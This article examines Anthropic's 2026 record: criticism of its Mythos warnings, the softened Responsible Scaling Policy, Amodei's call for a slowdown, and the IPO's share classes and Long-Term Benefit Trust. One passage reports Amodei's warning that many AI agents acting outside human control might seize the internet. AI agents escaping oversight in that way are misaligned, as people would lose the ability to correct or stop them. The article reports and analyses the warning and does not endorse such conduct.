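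The charge that Anthropic's warnings were marketing is almost impossible to disprove, because a warning can be true and still help sales. Criddle's criticism of the sharing plan is easier to check. She called it "a really nice idea" that had come after the fact, since Anthropic's own research had found suspected state hackers using Claude Code, its programming tool, against governments, hospitals and banks. She also cited a Bloomberg investigation that found a group outside the programme had got into Mythos. AI Directory describes a plan to expand access to 150 organisations in 15 countries, which would make intruders harder to keep out if Anthropic could not do so with few partners.

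Ahmed said that whenever the FT wrote about Mythos, plenty of commenters accused it of acting as part of Anthropic's "marketing arm". The reply on the programme was that many people were asking whether Mythos threatened their cyber defences, and that if it did, they needed to prepare.

That justifies covering the story, but the readers were complaining about how the paper covered it. The episode itself is a better defence, because it spent several minutes on the marketing charge and included Criddle's doubts about Anthropic's controls. However, nobody on it mentioned that the FT's chatbot was built on Claude, which was relevant to the readers' complaint.

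### Does more money make Anthropic a normal company?

Thornhill's main argument on the podcast was that taking investors' money makes a company like Anthropic behave more and more like a "normal company", even if no one there acts in bad faith. A leading AI company needs enormous amounts of capital, computing power and data, which it can get only by telling investors a convincing financial story or by belonging to a rich parent, as DeepMind belongs to Google. Each new shareholder expects a return, and those obligations accumulate. He granted that Anthropic's founders had started with "incredibly noble purpose". Ahmed cited Google, which once had the motto "don't be evil", as a precedent.

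The growth figures on the programme show how much investors had come to expect. They put Anthropic's revenue at about $100mn in 2023, $1bn in 2024 and close to $10bn in 2025, and suggested that $100bn was conceivable for 2026. (At least the 2024 figure looks like run-rate revenue for that December, not the year's actual sales.)

Criddle gave some evidence on the other side, saying that Anthropic's staff rarely leave and that many are idealists who give part of their salary to charity. The donations are good evidence of their motives, but retention is weaker evidence because employees with shares in a company about to list have another reason to stay. A Fortune headline put the staff's combined gain from the November listing at $430bn.

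The Pentagon dispute is a harder case for Thornhill's argument. Losing the $200mn agreement would not have hurt Anthropic much, since its run-rate revenue was more than $47bn. But Amodei knew two days before he refused that Hegseth was also threatening Anthropic's business with every defence contractor. Anthropic later told the courts that the designation had cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Thornhill noted that OpenAI and Google picked up some of the Pentagon's contracts, and a normal company would probably have signed too.

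In the same week that Anthropic held firm on what customers could do with Claude, it loosened the rules for its own development. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out when the company should slow development or strengthen its safeguards. According to Axios' *The race to catch Claude* (2026), Anthropic said it would soften the policy's central commitment because a safety pledge by one company could not survive while its rivals had no such constraints.

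This supports Thornhill's conclusion, but Anthropic gave competition as the cause, not its shareholders. The two are connected, since investors are paying for a company that stays near the front, but Anthropic would have faced the same rivals without outside shareholders. Lapshin and Kotova's account suggests that the FT interview allowed for this by referring to the fierce competition of shareholder capitalism.

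The podcast discussed whether Anthropic could keep its principles, but surprisingly did not mention the revision. Criddle wondered whether commercial pressure would eventually squeeze the model welfare team, which studies whether AI systems experience anything like distress. The revision, which Anthropic had made and publicly explained ten weeks earlier, was a larger concession than squeezing that team would be.

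Anthropic was again accused of cutting corners in September, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and left the industry. Coxon, who had come from OpenAI, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, and cited its testing for dangerous capabilities and its Responsible Scaling Policy. The testing is a fair point, but the policy was less reassuring than it would have been before February.

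### Chips, regulation and a slower pace

Anthropic's policy positions drew a similar suspicion, that what it recommends for the world also benefits Anthropic. The suspicion fits some of these positions much better than others.

In 2025 Amodei called for controls on exports of advanced chips to China and opposed a proposed ten-year moratorium on AI regulation, as Big Technology noted in a profile. Fortune's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words* (2025) covered his public dispute with Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, who had rebuked him over the chips. The FT's podcast discussed China in terms of Amodei's convictions and did not mention chip exports. Thornhill said the Pentagon had tried to paint Amodei as a "peacenik" when he was very hawkish. Amodei wanted democracies to reach human-level AI first, and was excited that Mythos might help them "dissolve" authoritarian regimes.

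Export controls help Anthropic by holding back the Chinese developers that Amodei expects to copy its models. But they also reduce the sales of Nvidia, whose chips Anthropic needs and which later promised to invest in the company. Supporting the controls puts Anthropic in conflict with an important supplier, so its position is probably due more to conviction than to self-interest.

Amodei told the FT that governments should treat AI like cars and aeroplanes, which are valuable but can kill if built badly. He wanted mandatory assessments, the equivalent of checking a car for brakes and seat belts, and suggested that a body such as the Frontier Model Forum could set the standards. The AI industry backs the Forum, so the companies being assessed would have helped write the standards.

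In a June essay on his website, Amodei wrote that transparency laws and export controls were "not enough", though they had previously seemed to be all that was possible. He now wanted mandatory testing for risks involving cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and he wanted the government to be able to block models that failed. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse him of trying to lock in Anthropic's dominance.

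The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* compared the testing plan to drug companies designing an approval process so costly that makers of cheap generics could never enter the market. The comparison is loose, because a drug company's own product is already on sale, whereas Anthropic's next model would have to pass the same tests as everyone else's. It fits better for developers who release models for anyone to download, because they have less money for compliance and cannot recall a model once it is out. In August, Fortune (2026) quoted Amodei's answer that Anthropic tries "very hard to make proposals that disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies". Whether a particular law disadvantages those companies depends on details such as the size of company it covers.

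Anthropic first raised the idea of slowing AI development in June, days after filing confidentially to go public. It suggested in a blog post that a slowdown might benefit the world, provided that the company's global peers agreed and someone could enforce the agreement. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) recalled critics' old phrase for such statements, "doom marketing".

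On 12 September, a few days after Coxon's resignation, Amodei went further and called on AI companies to slow down. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns* reported his warning that large numbers of AI agents acting outside human control might seize the internet, perhaps within six months. The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI supported a voluntary slowdown. In the spring, Amodei had told the FT "We don't see anything slowing down", a remark quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei declares "there is no end to the rainbow"*. The two statements are consistent, because if progress won't slow by itself, only a deliberate decision can slow it.

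The charge of self-interest is harder to settle here. A slowdown that binds everyone would tend to preserve companies' current positions, and Anthropic was near the top. However, the company was about to sell shares to people who were paying for fast growth, and its chief executive was asking for slower growth. Anthropic could show that it meant the proposal by slowing down alone, but in February it had weakened its main pledge, arguing that no company could keep such a promise by itself.

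## The stock market listing and the trust that elects most of the board, December 2025 to December 2026

In December 2025 the FT reported that Anthropic was considering an IPO, had hired the law firm Wilson Sonsini to advise on it, and might list in 2026. *Anthropic considers IPO despite warnings that excess liquidity is blowing a bubble* (Edwards, 2025) relayed the report and the company's denial that it had made any such plans. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the company had not made a definitive decision.

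The choice of lawyers was weak evidence by itself, because Wilson Sonsini had already helped to design Anthropic's governing trust and the company could have been asking its usual lawyers a routine question. But the FT was right about both the firm and the year. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, lists Wilson Sonsini as counsel, and trading began on 19 November.

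On 1 June Anthropic (2026) announced that it had sent US regulators a confidential draft of its prospectus. This put the company in a "quiet period", which limits what it can say about its finances. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s $2trn IPO is priced below what AI stocks already fetch* pointed out that the figures circulating at the time came from investors who stood to gain.

The warning applies to the valuation that featured most prominently in the FT's coverage that summer. According to Gerut (2026), a handful of Anthropic's backers told the paper in August that they expected a listing in October at $2tn or more. The Week's *Anthropic* quotes the FT's George Hammond calling this "a dizzying figure". A $2tn valuation was more than double the one at which investors had bought in May.

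### How the trust works

Shareholders normally elect a company's directors and can remove them, so directors have good reason to put shareholders' returns first. The directors of a public benefit corporation may legally weigh other interests too, but only shareholders can hold them to account. Anthropic gave this as its reason for creating the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it called "a different kind of stockholder".

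The trust owns one special share, called Class T, which carries no claim on Anthropic's profits or value but lets the trust elect and remove some of the directors. The number of seats it controls grew in stages as time passed and Anthropic raised more money, and the company promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years. The trust now has the right to fill four of the seven seats.

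Five trustees decide how to use the share. Anthropic's board picked the first five after a year-long search, and the trustees now elect their successors. They serve one-year terms and have no financial stake in the company.

Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, is the only one of the original five trustees who remains. He runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, who joined in the summer of 2026; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, who joined in October. The fifth place has been vacant since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge, left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. His successors now know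 that a trustee can move to a senior job at the company, though his move doesn't show that he was too easy on it as a trustee.

The board also had a vacancy. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Dario and Daniela Amodei held two of the seven seats in early October, and Yasmin Razavi held a third on behalf of investors. The trust's directors were Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former official in the Trump White House; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis. Jay Kreps had resigned from the trust's fourth seat in May, and the trust had not replaced him.

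So the trust had chosen only three of the six sitting directors. Under the company's charter at the time, the chief executive broke ties, and Amodei's side could therefore have won a vote against all three. The trust could have ended this at any time by filling the seat.

### The founders' share and the employees' vote

The trust elects most of Anthropic's board but has little other power. Anthropic's seven co-founders control most other shareholder votes, including the election of the remaining three directors, through a single Class F share. That share carries 50.1 per cent of the general vote, however many other shares Anthropic issues.

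In August, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported the plan to give founders extra votes, citing two people familiar with the matter, and noted that Anthropic's leaders had never had such votes. In September the site reported the 50.1 per cent figure, which the prospectus later confirmed. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) carried the September story through Reuters.

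Anthropic has five classes of common stock:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9 per cent of the general vote in total while Class F exists | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1 per cent of the general vote | No |
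| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares. Together, the founders own roughly a tenth of the company. They have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, which would leave them with about 2 per cent of Anthropic but still 50.1 per cent of the vote.

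If most of the founders cannot agree how to vote the Class F share, its votes split in the same proportions as the public's votes. The share disappears once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days. After that, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board will divide into three groups serving three-year terms, which would make the whole board slower to replace.

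Anthropic said bluntly in the prospectus that holders of Class A shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a shareholder vote. The news site BizNews republished the FT's coverage of this point for South African readers under the headline "FT on Anthropic's $2tn IPO: big returns, little say for SA investors". The headline is presumably BizNews's own, since the FT does not write mainly for South Africans. It presents the investment as a trade in which investors give up control and get a share of the profits.

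Investors have accepted similar bargains elsewhere. In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the US had more than one class of stock, according to figures Lichtenberg took from the finance professor Jay Ritter. Since 1980 such companies have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while technology companies with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This doesn't show that founder control improves returns, because founders can demand it most easily when investors are already eager to buy. The trust makes Anthropic's arrangement unusual. Meta's founder can outvote the other shareholders but makes money when they do, whereas most of Anthropic's directors answer to people who gain nothing if the share price rises.

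Employees have their own vote, which can act as a check on the trust. In September The Information described it as a tie-breaker on some corporate matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. If so, the trust controls the board only as long as either the founders or the employees are willing to let it. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) described the employees' vote more cautiously, as a vote on specified protections.

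### The FT's Big Read on the trust

The FT examined the trust in "Anthropic's IPO set to test external trust with power over board", a Big Read, the paper's format for long reported features. The article reported that trustees met regularly, received advance notice of model launches and had encouraged Anthropic to limit the release of Mythos. It also reported a provision for removal by holders of 85 per cent of votes and compared the trust with the OpenAI board that tried and failed to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023.

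The FT put the trust's share of the board at four of seven seats. The prospectus supports this as a description of the trust's rights, since Anthropic states there that the trust's directors "together will constitute a majority of the authorized members". The authorized members include the empty seat, and for months the trust's directors made up half of those actually sitting.

Regular meetings and advance notice fit the trust's formal role. Popular AI found that the prospectus explicitly denies trustees any authority over daily management or strategy, so their influence comes from choosing directors and giving advice. The charter also entitles the trust to notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, as loops found. Launching a model differs from transferring one, so the notice of launches that the FT described may be a custom or come from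 an unpublished agreement.

The Mythos example is the most interesting of the FT's claims because it concerns an actual decision, but Anthropic might have made the same decision if the trust had no power. Trustees encouraged a limited release and Anthropic made one, but the company already knew from its own testing how dangerous the model could be. The example would be stronger evidence of the trust's influence if Anthropic's executives had wanted to sell Mythos to everybody and the trust had talked them out of it.

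Anthropic had previously described the 85 per cent threshold only vaguely. Its original account of the trust said that "sufficiently large supermajorities" of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The company called this a failsafe for an experiment that might go wrong, and said the required majority would rise as the trust gained power. According to loops, the charter contains no such override, so it must be in the trust's agreement. That agreement was still unpublished in early October.

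If the 85 per cent threshold refers to general votes, the founders' new share means that nobody can reach it without them, because all the other shareholders together have 49.9 per cent. The founders would need another 34.9 points, or about 70 per cent of everyone else's votes. Outside investors could then never remove the trust against the founders' wishes, which protects it from the pressure that a listing brings. But the founders, whom the trust is partly there to check, would be the only people who could start the process with a realistic chance of success.

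### Could the trust stop Anthropic?

Critics doubt that the trust could make Anthropic do anything its leaders strongly opposed, and some point first to who the trustees are. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar quoted in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), calls the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" and notes that the founders were involved in selecting the first group. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance, not for AI safety. The current membership supports his view, since none of the four trustees is known mainly for AI safety, although Anthropic lists it first among the kinds of expertise trustees should have. One of the original trustees, the researcher Paul Christiano, was known mainly for AI safety. He joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026.

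Frazier also found no explicit mandate in the prospectus about who has the final say on releasing a powerful but possibly dangerous model. This objection is more serious than the one about character, because even brave trustees need a formal power to use. OpenAI now has a clearer rule under its 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, which lets a safety committee within its non-profit parent halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

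Other critics object to the trust's secrecy. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, calls the trust opaque and, unlike those who consider it powerless, describes its influence as enormous, including the power to block important decisions. Outsiders could hold either view because the trust's terms were not public. Loops also raised the possibility that an unpublished voting agreement tells the trust how to appoint directors.

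A defender of the trust could reply that choosing directors is a real power, and the one that matters most in a crisis, because directors can dismiss a chief executive. The trust can also replace any director it chose who refuses to act. Anthropic created the trust for rare and extreme events, not ordinary commercial decisions, so a record of little visible action does not show that it has failed.

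The OpenAI comparison tests this reply quite severely. OpenAI's board had every legal right to dismiss Altman on 17 November 2023, and he was back four days later because employees revolted and investors applied huge pressure. Most of the directors who had removed him then left. (An independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about safety.)

Anthropic is better protected from investors than OpenAI was, but no better protected from its staff. Amazon and Google have no votes, and Mowshowitz calculates that the company had $131bn on hand even before the listing, so no single backer could quickly leave it short of cash. OpenAI's employees had to threaten to leave, whereas Anthropic's have a formal vote that, on Mowshowitz's reading, could help to overrule the trust. They also own shares whose price would probably fall if the board dismissed Dario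 Amodei. The trust therefore looks most useful in a dispute where the employees agree with it, for example if investors pressed for a release that the staff thought reckless.

Because the trust elects most of Anthropic's directors, the company counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and need not have an independent nominating committee. According to KSL, Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president, on its nominating committee.

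### Revenue and credit before the sale

The Financial Times put Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8bn. Mowshowitz gives the same figure, which he took from Bloomberg, and adds that it was up 45 per cent on the previous quarter, which implies second-quarter revenue of about $11.6bn.

The October prospectus did not contain full third-quarter results. Some people accused Anthropic of hiding them, but Mowshowitz thought this unfair, because the company filed only 26 days after the quarter ended and he expected the results in the next amendment. Mawson (2026), in *Anthropic’s $2tn IPO bet divides analysts*, reports revenue of more than $6.6mn for each of Anthropic's 5,300 employees in the year to September, or about $35bn in total. As a rough check, if the second and third quarters brought in $28.4bn, the two before them brought in about $6.6bn, which is plausible for a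 company whose run-rate revenue was close to $10bn at the start of the year.

$16.8bn a quarter is about $67bn a year, compared with the $47bn run rate that Anthropic gave in May. Mowshowitz still called the growth disappointing, and partly blamed customers' dislike of some of Anthropic's recent models and stronger competition from OpenAI.

The prospectus also showed a loss of about $80bn. Mowshowitz attributes it to Anthropic's convertible notes, which rose in value along with its shares. Accounting rules treat that rise as a loss even though no money leaves the company. Anthropic had positive cash flow of $3.9bn in the first half of 2026.

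The FT also reported that Anthropic had a credit rating of BB+, based on selected company data. BB+ is a speculative or "junk" grade, one step below investment grade. A rating based on selected data is less informative to lenders than one based on full accounts, but a cautious grade seems reasonable. Mowshowitz estimated Anthropic's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800bn, about six times the cash it held.

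### The price and the first weeks of trading

As the sale approached, the FT reported that bankers were planning for a valuation of $1.5tn, below the $2tn investors had talked about in August. In October, Reuters gave a range of $1.5tn to $2tn and said the company might raise $100bn or more.

By mid-November the terms looked more modest. *Anthropic's IPO and the Danger to All of Us* (Blakeley, 2026) links to an FT report as its source for a plan to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. The sale would have raised at most $64.4bn and valued Anthropic at up to $1.4tn.

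Demand turned out to be much stronger. *Anthropic’s listing draws massive interest from S’pore retail investors* (Lim, 2026) reports that investors asked for six to seven times as many shares as were available. Anthropic and its existing shareholders sold 980 million shares at $83 each, for a total of $81.3bn, beating SpaceX's June record of $75bn. Anthropic itself sold all but about 24 million of the shares, so it received nearly all of the money.

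The offer price valued Anthropic at about $1.5tn, as the bankers had planned. The August figure of $2tn was a third too high, and the forecast of an October listing was a month too early. It is roughly what one would expect that the bankers' figure was more accurate, since bankers, unlike existing investors, have to find a price at which they can sell the shares.

The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, briefly valuing Anthropic at about $2tn, the figure in Gibson's (2026) headline, *Anthropic valued at $2trn in record IPO*. The shares closed at $97.17, up 17 per cent on the offer price, according to *Anthropic lists with a bang, then market blinks* (Mawson, 2026). At that price the company was worth about $1.75tn, but Mawson gives $1.27tn, taken from a website that appears to leave out some classes of shares.

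Within a week the price had fallen below $83, Thomas Terrats wrote in Fortune's "Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?" (December 2026). By 4 December it was about 45 per cent above the offer price, according to another Fortune article that month, on OpenAI's revenue growth. That is about $120 a share, or nearly $2.2tn for the whole company. The valuation that investors discussed with the FT in August was right for December, but not for the time they were talking about.
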